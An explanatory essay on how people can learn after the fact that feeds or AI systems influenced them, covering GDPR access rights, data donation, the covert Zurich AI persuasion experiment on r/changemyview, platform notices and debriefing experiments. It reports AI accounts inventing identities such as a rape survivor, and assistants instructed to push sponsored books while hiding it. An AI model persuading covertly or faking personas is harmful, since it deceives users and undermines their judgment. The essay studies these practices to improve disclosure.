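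The Court held that a company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, clearly enough for the person to understand which of her data it used and how. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because most people could not follow it. The Court suggested that a company might instead tell the person how far different data would have changed the result. A company that objects on grounds of trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides. National law cannot automatically rule out access whenever a trade secret is at stake.

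A stock sentence about comments the user never wrote would clearly fail this demanding standard, because it does not describe the procedure TikTok applied. The Court's suggestion comes close to what Ines wanted. The operator of her feed might tell her that if she had watched half as many cycling videos, 55% of the posts she saw about the driving charge would have been in favor, instead of 67%. She would still not learn how her feed had changed her opinion.

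### Whether a recommendation is a decision

All this helps Ines only if a recommendation counts as an automated decision under Article 22. In September 2025, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, published draft guidelines for consultation on how the DSA and the GDPR fit together. In them, the Board took the view that showing a user particular content through a recommender system may in some cases amount to such a decision.

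A platform could then make these feed recommendations only if the user explicitly consented, they were necessary for a contract with her, or a law authorized them. Where it relied on consent or a contract, it would generally have to let her contest the decision and ask for a human to review it. She could also demand an explanation that met the *Dun & Bradstreet* standard. Human review would make little sense for thousands of recommendations a month, so platforms would probably concentrate on obtaining consent and preparing explanations.

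But the Board's guidelines do not bind the courts, and the effect on the user must still be significant. Data protection authorities have long held that most targeted advertising falls below this threshold, with exceptions for cases such as a person in financial difficulty who keeps seeing advertisements for high-interest loans. A single post about a driving charge would almost certainly fall below it too. The 1,200 posts that Ines saw might together have had a significant effect, but Article 22 refers to "a decision", and it isn't obvious that 18 months of small decisions can be counted together. To show that the recommendations affected her significantly, Ines would also need an estimate of their effect, which is the information she was missing.

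### A proposal to narrow access requests

The European Commission's Digital Omnibus package, proposed in November 2025, would weaken the right of access somewhat. A company could refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person was abusing the right for purposes other than protecting their data. Companies could also show more easily that a request was excessive. At present, a person does not have to give a reason for a request. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 2023 (case C-307/22), when a patient wanted his dental records to prepare a claim against his dentist.

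The new wording would probably still protect Ines's request, since wanting to know how a company used her data to shape her feed is close to the core of data protection. Someone who requests her data to give it to researchers or use it in a lawsuit would be less certain of protection, and much would depend on how courts read the word "abuse". The package would also make it easier to justify an automated decision as necessary for a contract, even if a human could have made the same decision. Platforms would have an interest in that change if feeds came under Article 22.

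### Rebuilding a feed from a downloaded history

Researchers already use access rights through data donation, in which volunteers request their own data from a platform and share a copy. Zannettou and colleagues (2024) collected the histories of 347 TikTok users this way for *Analyzing User Engagement with TikTok's Short Format Video Recommendations using Data Donations*. The files contained 9.2 million recommended videos, or about 26,500 per person, which is more than any user could remember. Users did not watch most of the videos to the end, so even a complete exposure record overstates what a person took in.

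In *TikTok and the Art of Personalization*, Vombatkere and colleagues (2024) used such data to estimate how much of a feed is personalized. They treated each user's history as a timeline and sorted its videos into two groups. A video counted as "exploitation" if it was related to interests the user had already shown, which suggested that the system was acting on them. Otherwise it counted as "exploration", because the system seemed to be trying something new. They ran the same analysis on automated accounts for comparison.

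Only around 30–50% of the videos appeared to reflect the user's interests and past behavior. Following accounts and liking videos personalized a feed the most. The researchers inferred these figures from outside TikTok, using observable features that they describe as intuitive but not exhaustive. The method would miss personalization if TikTok recommended a video because people with similar habits had enjoyed it, and the video shared no visible feature with anything the user had watched.

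When Mosnar and colleagues repeated earlier TikTok experiments with automated accounts in January and February 2025, they found that, contrary to the earlier results, watching a video influenced the feed more than following its creator did. TikTok may have changed in the meantime, but the researchers also found another possible explanation. They had requested the automated accounts' data under the GDPR and compared it with what the accounts had done. The viewing histories matched almost exactly, but the likes and follows were missing for most accounts. The same was true of accounts that real people used only through the website. TikTok's recommender system may never have received those signals, which could explain why following a creator had less influence.

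Users who want to look back at their own feeds can probably rely on the viewing history, which matters most for an exposure record. It was reliable when checked, although the check covered a small number of accounts on one platform. Gaps elsewhere in the file are weaker evidence, since a missing like does not prove that the user never pressed the button.

With a file like this, Ines could sort the 1,200 posts by date and by the side they took. Suppose she found 200 posts for the charge and 200 against in the first six months, then 600 for and 200 against in the following year. The overall ratio of two to one would hide the change from a balanced feed to one that leaned three to one. She could check whether the change came soon after she discovered cycling videos. If it did, that would suggest a link, but the city might have launched its plans in the same month, which could have changed everyone's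 feed. Comparing her file with those of other residents would help distinguish these explanations, which is a good reason for users to donate their data as well as download it.

### What the files leave out

A downloaded history starts with the posts that reached the screen, after the selection has already happened. Meta's *Instagram Explore AI system* describes three earlier stages: retrieval, early-stage ranking and late-stage ranking. Systems of this type usually gather a large pool of candidates, discard most of them with a quick model, and rank the rest with a more elaborate one. Meta adds that its models and the signals they use change frequently. Such public descriptions are not always dependable. *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act* (Fabbri, 2026) documents that Facebook's page on how it selects notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025.

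The files that users can download typically contain none of the intermediate results:

| Missing from the file | What Ines could have learned from it |
|---|---|
| Posts the system considered but did not show | Whether it passed over posts against the charge or had few to choose from |
| The score of each post | Whether posts in favor ranked higher by a wide margin or a tiny one |
| The reasons for the scores | Whether cycling videos, her location or something else made the difference |
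| The interests the system had inferred at the time | When it began to expect that she would engage with posts in favor |
| Experiments the company was running on her feed | Whether part of the tilt came from a test of a new feature |

Ines could ask for some of this in a formal request. A score that predicts how likely she is to click on a post is information about her, so it arguably counts as personal data. But Article 15 of the GDPR covers only data that the company still has. A feed may score hundreds of posts each time she opens the app, and the company has little reason to store the results for long. Recital 64 says that companies should not keep personal data solely to answer possible requests. If the company deleted the scores after a week, a request at the end of the 18 months would recover almost none of them.

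## Notices sent to people after they had been influenced

A notice from whoever ran or hosted the influence can reach people who had no reason to suspect it, while downloads and access requests only help people who think to ask. Such notices are rare, and the few that companies and researchers have sent left out much of what they knew. The best-documented recent case comes from Reddit, a large discussion site, where AI accounts argued with unsuspecting users for four months.

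### The AI accounts on r/changemyview

On the Reddit forum r/changemyview, which has about 3.8 million members, people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From November 2024 to March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich used the forum to test how well language models persuade people, without telling anyone on the forum. Their summary, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), describes the procedure.

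Some replies came from models that had seen only the post. For others, a separate model first read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed her gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, so that the reply could be tailored to her. The remaining replies came from a model trained on earlier comments that had won deltas. For each post, the system drafted 16 replies and a language model chose the best in a knockout tournament. An account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes. The researchers said they had reviewed every comment to make sure it was not harmful.

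Tailored replies won a delta 18% of the time, untailored replies 17%, replies from the model trained on earlier comments 9%, and human replies 3%. These figures cover 478 of the 1,061 posts, because the researchers dropped posts that somebody later deleted. The gap between 18% and 17% is well within the margin of error, so the profiling, the most intrusive part of the study, may have added nothing. A delta also records only that a user said her mind had changed, and the change may not have lasted.

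In many of the comments, the AI made up an identity or personal experience. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* quotes one account that wrote as a male survivor of statutory rape, another that criticized Black Lives Matter "as a Black man", and a third that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. In *How Far Did They Go?*, Jaidka and Ahmed (2026) used a language model to label 1,532 of the comments and found that 42.9% claimed an identity or personal experience in the first person. They checked 100 of the labels by hand and found no systematic errors.

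The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that AI had written the comments, but this doesn't show that no one noticed. Logan MacGregor, who later became a moderator of the forum, told the podcast Community Signal that he had recognized one of the accounts as a bot during the experiment. He thought it was part of a foreign misinformation campaign and did not report it.

### What users could find out

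The researchers wrote to the forum's volunteer moderators on 17 March 2025, after finishing the experiment. According to The Atlantic's *The Worst Internet-Research Ethics Violation I Have Ever Seen* (2025), they asked to "debrief" the forum, and the moderators' anger surprised them. The moderators wanted an apology and a promise not to publish, but the researchers refused both. The moderators also complained to the university. On 26 April, they told the forum's members about the experiment, 40 days after learning of it themselves.

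The notice was a public post on the forum. It described the experiment and some of the false identities, and it listed the AI accounts that were still active. When a user asked about the closed accounts, MacGregor listed those too. Members who saw the post could search their old discussions for the names, but nobody told them individually that they had been talking to one of the accounts.

Users soon found it harder to look back at the comments they had received. Reddit banned the accounts and worked with the moderators to remove the accounts' comments. Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* reported that many comments had disappeared, though 404 Media had archived some. Reddit later allowed the moderators to release an archive of 1,532 comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed studied. The Decoder put the total at 1,783. If both counts are right,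 the archive is missing about one comment in seven, and a user who received one of those would not find it there.

The archive also leaves out how the system produced each comment. Jaidka and Ahmed could not tell which model had written a comment or whether it had used a profile of the recipient. A user who found a reply to her own post could read the reply, but could not learn whether another model had first searched her history or what that model had inferred about her ethnicity and politics.

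The researchers could have told her. They needed a poster's username to read her history, and Reddit has private messages. They also needed a record of which kind of reply each post had received to calculate their results. Yet when MacGregor gave his interview, after the researchers had finally apologized, he still did not know whether everyone who had interacted with the accounts would be told, or whether the researchers would delete all the data. People who had read the comments without replying would be harder to reach, since only Reddit could have known who they were.

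### How the institutions responded

The university's ethics committee had reviewed the plan in April 2024. It called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants "as much as possible" and follow the platform's rules, according to Retraction Watch's *AI-Reddit study leader gets warning* (2025). This advice was not binding. According to Search Engine Journal, the moderators said that the researchers had first planned to use arguments based on values, then switched to personalized ones without consulting the committee again.

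At first the university defended publication. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes the university's reply to the moderators, in which it argued that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning and promised stricter reviews and coordination with online communities before future experiments. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands. By the end of April, the researchers had decided not to publish.

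These responses dealt with the researchers' conduct and the forum's future. None gave affected users more information about their own exchanges, and removing the comments left those users with less information than before.

The researchers maintained that people had to be unaware for the test to be realistic, because real manipulators don't announce themselves. That is an argument for secrecy during the experiment, but it doesn't justify leaving people uninformed once the data are in. Researchers can also study covert persuasion with some consent. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026), all 3,160 American voters agreed beforehand that they might encounter persuasive information. For eight weeks, some of them used a chatbot that had hidden instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income whenever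 the subject fitted the conversation.

The covert arguments moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the effect of one openly persuasive conversation. The researchers acknowledge that the advance warning may have made people more wary. Even so, the moderators of r/changemyview could have posted a similar general warning, which would have given members far more information than they received.

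### Facebook's experiment on emotions

Several scholars compared the Reddit case with an earlier scandal. For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people, without asking them, to see whether emotions spread between users. Kramer, Guillory and Hancock published the results in *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks* (2014). Facebook hid a share of friends' posts containing positive words from some people, and a share of those containing negative words from others. People who saw fewer positive posts then used about one fewer positive word per thousand, a tiny effect.

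Facebook did not debrief the participants. The paper argued that they had consented by accepting the company's data use policy when they signed up. Participants learned of the experiment from the press in June 2014 and had no way to check whether Facebook had altered their feeds. The journal's editors then published an expression of concern, writing that the study may not have been fully consistent with the principles of obtaining informed consent and letting participants opt out. They noted, however, that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the US rules on research with people.

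### The notices about Russian accounts

In 2017 and 2018, Facebook and Twitter notified users individually. The Internet Research Agency, a company in St Petersburg, had run accounts that posed as Americans before and after the 2016 presidential election. Facebook estimated that up to 126 million people had seen posts from the agency's pages.

In December 2017, Facebook opened a Help Center page that showed logged-in users which of the Internet Research Agency's Facebook pages and Instagram accounts they had liked or followed between January 2015 and August 2017. One example was "Heart of Texas", which promoted Texan secession. The Help Center page did not show any of the agency's posts, and it excluded people who had only seen them, for example because a friend had shared one. Facebook argued that reliably identifying those people would be much harder.

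That exclusion applied to nearly everyone. DiResta and colleagues counted about 3.3 million followers of the agency's Facebook pages in *The Tactics & Tropes of the Internet Research Agency* (2018), a report for the US Senate. Even if these were all different people, they would make up less than 3% of the 126 million. The true share was probably lower, since many people follow several pages on similar themes. Followers also had to find the Help Center page to learn anything.

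Twitter emailed people, so they did not have to search for the information themselves. It announced in January 2018 that it would notify 677,775 people in the United States, and soon raised the number to about 1.4 million. These people had followed one of the agency's accounts or engaged with its tweets, for instance by liking or retweeting them. The email told recipients only that Twitter believed they had followed or interacted with such accounts during the election period, and that the message was purely for their information. It did not name the account or reproduce the tweet.

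Twitter acknowledged that its emails would not reach everyone who had seen the tweets. It never published how many people had seen them, so nobody can work out what share it notified. The same email could go to someone who had liked a single joke and to someone who had read the agency's tweets every day for a year, so recipients could not tell how much of the material they had seen. *Exposure to the Russian Internet Research Agency foreign influence campaign on Twitter* (Eady et al., 2023) linked survey respondents to their Twitter accounts and found that 1% of users accounted for 70% of exposures.

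### What research ethics requires

For decades, researchers who deceive people have had rules about telling them afterward. In the United States, the main regulation is the Common Rule, which covers research conducted or funded by most federal agencies. An ethics board can waive consent if the risk is minimal, the study would not be practicable without the waiver, and the waiver does not harm participants' rights and welfare. The board must also ensure that participants receive relevant information afterward "whenever appropriate", which leaves it a lot of discretion. A separate exemption for harmless behavioral experiments allows deception only if participants have agreed in advance that the researchers may mislead them.

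The American Psychological Association's ethics code allows psychologists to use deception only if the study has significant value and no honest method is feasible, and never where they can expect the study to cause severe emotional distress. They must explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends. They must also try to correct any misconceptions and let participants withdraw their data.

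The right to withdraw data goes further than the Common Rule, which guarantees that participants can leave a study without penalty. US government guidance lets researchers keep data they have already collected from someone who leaves. A person who learns of an experiment only after it has ended can no longer leave it, so she can refuse only by withdrawing her data.

These notices can be simple. In a 2022 computer science study, *How Much is Performance Worth to Users?*, researchers secretly slowed down participants' computers to find out how much speed was worth to them. Their ethics board required a full debriefing, which explained the slowdown and the reason for hiding it. Participants could then withdraw without giving a reason, and the researchers did not look at the data of anyone who withdrew.

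Neither American standard bound the Zurich researchers, but the bioethicist Samia Hurst, who sits on Switzerland's national ethics commission, applies a similar test in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). She would consider research without consent if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question and the knowledge seems worth it. Researchers would then have to inform participants as soon as possible, explain why they did not ask and let them keep their data out of the study. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission. She thinks the study probably was not low-risk because the AI posed as a trauma therapist, though she concedes that she might not have foreseen it.

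By these standards, the Reddit notice came late, since the researchers had finished collecting data before they told even the moderators. It also lacked an essential part, a way for members to withdraw their data. The problem was foreseeable. *Bots as Virtual Confederates* (Krafft, Macy and Pentland, 2016) had already proposed guidelines for experiments in which bots pose as people, because consent is often hard to obtain in them and deception is unavoidable.

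The larger gap in such rules is that they require a psychologist who misleads 50 students for ten minutes to tell them, but generally don't require the same of a company that rearranges hundreds of thousands of feeds. The Coalition for Independent Technology Research's *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) suggests that companies are probably running many more unethical AI experiments with even less oversight. It recommends that regulators and the industry support transparency no matter who runs the experiment.

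### Automating the debriefing

Researchers can debrief 50 students by talking to them, but they need software to debrief thousands of strangers known only by their usernames. Zong and Matias describe one such system in *Bartleby* (2022). The name comes from Herman Melville's clerk, who answers requests with "I would prefer not to".

The researchers start with a list of the accounts in their study and the data they have collected about each. The software sends every account a message with a link. The recipient logs in with the same account, which confirms that she is the right person without requiring her name or email address. She then sees an explanation of the study and the data the researchers hold about her, and she can tell them to leave her out of the study. Zong had earlier tried an automated debriefing with Twitter users who had received copyright complaints, a group that researchers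 can hardly ask for consent in advance.

The Zurich team could have used this design almost unchanged. Its weak point is the first message, because an unexpected link from an unknown account looks like a scam. Also, if a person's data stay in the study unless she objects, everyone who ignores the message counts as willing. Researchers should therefore be careful about citing a low number of objections as evidence that participants approved. Whether approval given afterward can amount to consent is a separate question.

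### What makes a notice usable

| Case | How people found out | What they could learn about themselves | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook's emotion experiment | Press reports | Nothing | Nearly two and a half years later |
| Facebook, Russian accounts | An optional Help Center page | Which pages and accounts they had liked or followed | Four months after the period it covered |
| Twitter, Russian accounts | An email | That they had followed or engaged with some account | 14 months after the election |
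| r/changemyview | A public post on the forum | Account names to search for, later an incomplete archive | At least 40 days after the experiment |

A public announcement alarms many people the influence never reached and misses some it did. Retraction Watch reported that Sara Gilbert, a researcher at Cornell University, wondered whether members of r/changemyview would still trust that they were talking to people. Individual notices could at least tell most members that no AI account had replied to their posts, but each notice has to be based on what happened to that person. In the experiment by Velez and colleagues, 40% of the people with the covertly persuasive chatbot never had a conversation in which it mentioned universal basic income. A notice to the whole group would have led that 40% to suspect an influence they had not received.

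The details matter most when the influence relied on a lie. Someone who reconsidered her view of sexual violence because of a survivor's story needs to know that this particular survivor did not exist. "You may have interacted with an AI account" does not help her, because she can't tell which of her beliefs to re-examine. (Whether people actually revise such beliefs when they learn the truth is a separate question, which experiments have tested.)

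The timing of a notice affects what the recipient can still do. A voter who learned in January 2018 about tweets from 2016 could not change her vote, and she may not have remembered the tweets. A notice sent within days would have reached her while she could still remember them and correct what she had passed on to friends.

Suppose one of the Zurich accounts had answered a post by Ines about the driving charge. The researchers would have had all the information they needed to write her a usable notice. They might tell her that on 3 February an AI account had claimed to run a bakery in a city with a similar charge, that no such bakery existed, and that the system had guessed her age and politics from her earlier posts. They would include the full exchange, list the factual claims she might want to check, and give her a button to remove her data from the study.

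A notice like this requires someone to keep a record of the exchange. Facebook, Twitter and Reddit removed the deceptive accounts for a good reason, to stop them from influencing anyone else. But they could have hidden the posts from the public and kept a copy for the people who had already interacted with the accounts.

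## Experiments that told people afterward that an AI had steered them

Even a perfect notice might not change Ines's mind. By the time she learns that the baker who argued with her about the driving charge was an AI account with an invented bakery, she may have found other reasons to support the charge or grown used to supporting it. Researchers can test how people respond to such news by letting an AI system steer them, telling them about it, and then asking them to choose or answer again. Two sets of experiments published in 2026 did this, one with books and the other with opinions on public issues.

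### A bookshop with hidden sponsors

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books to choose one from a catalog of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they picked. For each person, the software randomly marked a fifth of the displayed books as sponsored. Sponsored books were therefore no better on average than the rest, and someone choosing without steering would have picked one about 20% of the time.

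The researchers assigned each participant to one of five versions of the shop. One was an ordinary search page that listed sponsored books first. In the other four, participants talked to an AI assistant that was built on one of five leading models of early 2026 and showed them five books at a time. In the placement version, the assistant put the sponsored book first and described all five neutrally. In the persuasion version, it had instructions to push the sponsored book hard and never reveal that it was doing so. In the labeled version, it pushed just as hard, but the researchers warned participants in advance and marked the sponsored books. In the concealed version, it had extra instructions to keep participants from noticing the push.

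After choosing a book, participants said whether they had noticed any bias, and then decided whether to keep the book or take $1. In the debriefing, the researchers explained the experiment and identified the sponsored books. Participants could then choose between the book and the dollar again.

| Version of the shop | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Kept the book before debriefing | Kept it after debriefing | Net loss of keepers |
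|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | 11.7% | 33.1% | 31.8% | 5 of 133 |
| Chat, placement only | 26.8% | 10.7% | 30.3% | 27.0% | 13 of 122 |
| Chat, persuasion | 61.2% | 22.3% | 37.6% | 32.4% | 21 of 152 |
| Chat, labeled persuasion | 55.5% | 39.9% | 38.8% | 33.8% | 20 of 155 |
| Chat, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 14.6% | 38.2% | 33.0% | 21 of 154 |

When the assistant relied on placement alone, people picked sponsored books slightly more often than on the search page, a difference that could be chance. When it was instructed to persuade, they picked sponsored books 61.2% of the time, nearly three times the rate on the search page, and results were similar across all five models. The warning and the label lowered that rate by less than six points, which could also be chance. Some models presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. Concealment made the assistant less persuasive,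 but people still picked sponsored books about twice as often as chance would predict.

Few people noticed the steering. In the persuasion version, 22.3% reported any bias, though they usually identified the favored books correctly. On the search page and in the placement version, about one participant in nine reported bias, and their guesses about which books were favored were not much better than random.

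One reason may be that much of the steering lay in how the assistant described the other books. It wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one. Shoppers were more likely to choose a sponsored book when the assistant hedged about the alternatives or described them perfunctorily. The models picked these tactics themselves, so the tactics may not have caused the choices. Still, the pattern suggests that a shopper rereading an old chat would have to notice how little the assistant had said in favor of the four books she passed over, since its praise for the one she chose might seem fair.

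### One keeper in seven

After the debriefing, the share of participants keeping the book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions. Salvi and colleagues had predicted that the debriefing would not change anyone's decision.

The drop is larger as a share of the people who had kept their book, since only they could give it up. In the plain persuasion version, 152 of 404 participants had kept it at first. After the debriefing, 26 of them took the dollar instead and 5 others switched from the dollar to the book, leaving 131 keepers. That is a net loss of 21, or roughly one keeper in seven. The share was almost the same in the labeled and concealed versions.

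The loss was probably larger among people who had ended up with a sponsored book. The figures also include the 157 participants in the plain persuasion version who had picked an unsponsored book, and the debriefing gave them less reason to reconsider. If both kinds of book had the same keep rate, about 93 of the 152 keepers would have had a sponsored one. If all 26 people who gave up their book came from that group, more than a quarter of the group changed their minds. The published rates combine sponsored and unsponsored books, so the true share could be well below that.

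The size of the drop did not closely follow the size of the influence. The placement version had barely affected what people chose, yet it lost 13 of its 122 keepers, about one in nine. The gap between that and the persuasion versions could be chance. People seem to have reacted to the news that the assistant had sponsors at all, more than to how strongly it had swayed them. They could hardly have done otherwise, because nobody could tell them what they would have chosen without it. (The group totals set limits on how many choices the assistant changed, but cannot show whose.)

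Users of the search page hardly reacted to the same news. Salvi and colleagues suggest that the trust people develop in a conversation may be unusually easy to lose once they learn of a commercial motive. That seems plausible, since most people already expect shops to sell the top spots in their search results.

The labeled version's result is harder to explain, because its participants had read a warning and seen the labels throughout, yet gave up their books at about the same rate as people who had known nothing. The researchers think participants learned something about the book from the label but did not see the assistant's arguments as persuasion until the debriefing. Participants may also have given up their books to show disapproval after reading that they had taken part in a study of AI manipulation.

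### Why keeping the book is not approval

Most people who had kept their book still kept it after the debriefing. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the assistant had created "genuine conviction". They argue that people who had merely given in to pressure should have been quick to take the money, but before the debriefing, the share who kept their book did not differ significantly among the five versions. Participants in all five versions were also about equally confident that their book suited them.

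These results are good evidence that the assistant did not leave people with books they disliked. But a simpler explanation than conviction is that participants whom the assistant steered to a different book probably still got a decent one. The catalog came from readers' lists of the best books of the 2010s and 2020s, and the assistant offered titles close to what each person had asked for.

The choice is also weak evidence of whether people approved of how the assistant had influenced them, because it measured whether a particular book was worth more than a dollar to them. A participant who resented the steering but wanted to read the book had good reason to keep it.

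Participants also could not undo the steering by taking the dollar, because those who would have preferred a book the assistant had talked down could not ask for it. They had all made the same decision a few minutes earlier, and people often stick with an answer they have already given. More than 60% of participants had taken the dollar from the start, so they had no book to give up in protest. All participants had agreed beforehand to join studies that involve deception, and they may have minded it less than ordinary customers would.

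People may also have given up the book for different reasons. Some of the 26 may have begun to doubt the assistant's praise, and others may have rejected the book because the assistant had pushed it on them. A better test would let people choose again with a neutral assistant to see whether they still preferred the book. Researchers could then ask separately whether participants accepted how the first assistant had treated them.

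### Writing with a biased assistant

People may find it harder to take back an opinion than to give up a book, especially an opinion they have just defended in writing. Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues (2026), in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, studied this in two experiments with 2,582 participants. Participants wrote a short essay in an editor that suggested how to continue their text, much as some email programs do. The researchers had set up the language model that wrote the suggestions to favor one side. Participants could accept a suggestion by pressing tab, or ignore it and keep typing.

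*AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes a first experiment in which 1,485 people wrote about standardized testing in education. One group wrote without help, and another received suggestions of about 24 words each that favored the tests. In a survey afterward, the group that received the biased suggestions rated testing more favorably than the unassisted group by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, or about an eighth of the distance between its ends.

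A third group read the model's arguments as a fixed list before they started writing. The list had less effect than the suggestions, so the shift must have come partly from writing alongside the assistant, not only from new information. The roughly 30% of participants who accepted none of the suggestions also moved toward the assistant's side, perhaps because they had still read the suggestions and thought about how to respond.

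The second experiment tested whether telling people about the bias would help. The researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 participants weeks in advance, then had each write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The AI assistant's suggestions leaned liberal or conservative, depending on the topic. People who wrote with these suggestions shifted from their earlier opinions toward the assistant's position, while the control group did not shift.

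Some participants read a warning about the assistant's bias before they began, and others learned of the bias right after they finished. Neither the warning nor the debriefing reduced the shift, though the team had expected the warning to work because similar ones had helped against misinformation.

This result has limits. The researchers divided 1,097 people among several groups, so they could have missed a small benefit from the debriefing. They also measured only short-term effects, and a person might need a few days to reconsider an opinion. The debriefing covered the assistant's bias, not the merits of fracking, so participants still had to work out for themselves what the bias meant for their opinions.

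Participants were poorly equipped to correct for the assistant's bias. Most of those who saw the biased suggestions considered them reasonable and balanced, and most rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced their thinking. People who learn that a tool was biased can correct for it only if they believe it affected them and have some idea how much.

People may also consistently underestimate how much an AI influenced them. Wang and colleagues found that AI summaries had swayed people about twice as often as they recognized. In about 28% of cases, participants ranked customer reviews as more helpful than the AI summary even though the summary had moved their rating more. They made the opposite mistake in only about 5% of cases. If people rely on such impressions when they adjust their views, they will tend to correct too little for the AI's influence.

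### A debriefing long after the experiment

The autocomplete experiments extended an earlier one by several of the same researchers. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote a post about whether social media is good for society. Afterward, 45% of those whose assistant suggested text in favor of social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote without an assistant. Suggestions against social media had a similar effect in the opposite direction.

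Once they had the results, the researchers decided to share them with everyone who had taken part, including people from their pilot studies. They sent participants private messages inviting them to a short follow-up task that explained the experiment and its findings in plain language and linked to a nonpartisan overview of the arguments for and against social media. For a bonus of 50 cents, 1,469 people completed the task, half of them in under two minutes. The researchers described the 839 who left comments as "exceptionally positive".

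This notice was more informative than most of those that Facebook, Twitter and the Zurich team sent, and the response suggests that people are glad to be told. But participants' friendly comments about the study don't show that they went back to their earlier views. Jakesch and colleagues thought the shift had probably been temporary. They could have checked by repeating the question about social media. To separate the effect of the debriefing from the shift's ordinary fading over time, they would also have had to repeat the question to some participants before debriefing them.

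### Beliefs that outlive their evidence

A debriefing can fail to correct a belief even when it discredits all the evidence for that belief. In *Perseverance in Self-Perception and Social Perception* (1975), Ross, Lepper and Hubbard asked participants to tell real suicide notes from fictitious ones and gave them scores that had nothing to do with their answers. The scores led some participants to think they were very good at the task and others to think they were bad at it. The researchers then explained that they had fixed the scores in advance, but participants with high fake scores still rated their own ability higher than those with low ones did.

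Psychologists call this belief perseverance. A likely cause is that people explain a result to themselves as soon as they hear it. A participant with a high score might decide that she is good at reading people because her friends have always confided in her. After she learns that the score was fake, her friends still confide in her, so she seems to have a reason to keep the belief.

In *Perseverance of Social Theories*, Anderson, Lepper and Ross (1980) gave participants invented case histories suggesting either that risk-takers make good firefighters or that they make bad ones. Many still believed in the connection after learning that the cases were fictitious. The results suggested that coming up with an explanation for the connection helped the belief persist.

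Writing an essay with a biased assistant is a similar exercise. Participants spent the whole task producing reasons, and the assistant made it easier to come up with reasons for one side. By the debriefing, they had written those reasons into their own essays.

Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments could not identify exactly what caused the shift in opinions, but mentioned several possibilities. People may have adjusted their opinions to match what they had written, inferred their opinions from it, or found one side's arguments easier to recall. In each case, learning that the assistant was biased would not remove the cause, because people would still have written the essay and would still have the arguments in mind.

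The comparison with the suicide notes is limited, however. A fake score is worthless as evidence, so anyone who still relies on it is making a mistake, but an argument for standardized testing may be sound even if a biased assistant suggested it. Some participants may have kept their new opinion after the debriefing because they reconsidered the argument and still found it convincing. The experiment can't distinguish them from people who kept the opinion without reconsidering it, which is a reason to be cautious about using a return to the old opinion as the measure of a successful debriefing.

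In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues told some participants that the scores were fake and also explained how impressions can survive such news. This debriefing generally got rid of participants' mistaken beliefs about their own ability. That mattered to psychologists because their ethics rules oblige them to correct the misconceptions they create. A similar debriefing for a writing assistant could explain that people who use a biased assistant tend to move toward its position, and that most of them don't think they have.

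### Why corrections of false claims work better

Research on misinformation is more encouraging. In *The Global Effectiveness of Fact-Checking*, Porter and Wood (2021) tested fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and the United Kingdom. The fact-checks reduced belief in false claims by about 0.6 points on a five-point scale, a larger change than the biased autocomplete produced, and most of the effects were still detectable more than two weeks later.

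One difference is that a fact-check addresses a particular claim and usually says what is true instead. If Ines had read that a driving charge doubled bus fares in another city, a correction could give her the actual fares, so she would know which belief to drop and what to replace it with. A message that her writing assistant was biased gives her neither piece of information. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* makes the similar point that people who learn an AI system is manipulating them in conversation don't necessarily know what to do about its advice.

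Corrections also tend to work better on factual beliefs than on the attitudes that grew out of them. In *Belief Echoes*, Thorson (2016) corrected false negative claims about political candidates. People accepted the corrections but still thought less of the candidates than people who had never seen the claims. Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured attitudes, which may partly explain why their results differ from those of fact-checking studies.

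Beliefs also seem harder to correct when people have put work into them. *Debunking*, a meta-analysis of experiments on correcting misinformation by Chan and colleagues (2017), found that corrections had large effects overall, but weaker ones when people had come up with their own reasons to support the false information. The essay writers had been doing something very similar, and much more of it than someone who scrolls past a false headline.

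These explanations are compatible, and no experiment has yet measured how much each contributes. Wang and colleagues' study of product ratings offers some support for the first explanation. When participants read an AI summary and then customer reviews that contradicted it, they moved toward the reviews. The reviews had about as much influence when read second as when read first, whereas the summaries had much less when read second. Contrary information could displace the AI's influence even without a warning that the summary was unreliable. But participants had held these opinions about cameras and garbage bags for only a few minutes, and most presumably had no wish to defend them.

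The bookshop experiment fits the same pattern. Its participants learned in the debriefing exactly which books had sponsors, and they could act on that immediately by taking the dollar. Those in the autocomplete experiment learned something much vaguer and had no obvious way to respond.

This suggests that a detailed notice would work better for Ines if it also included the strongest opposing arguments, so that she had something to replace the baker's story with. Even then, it would probably do little about the points she had since repeated to friends in her own words.

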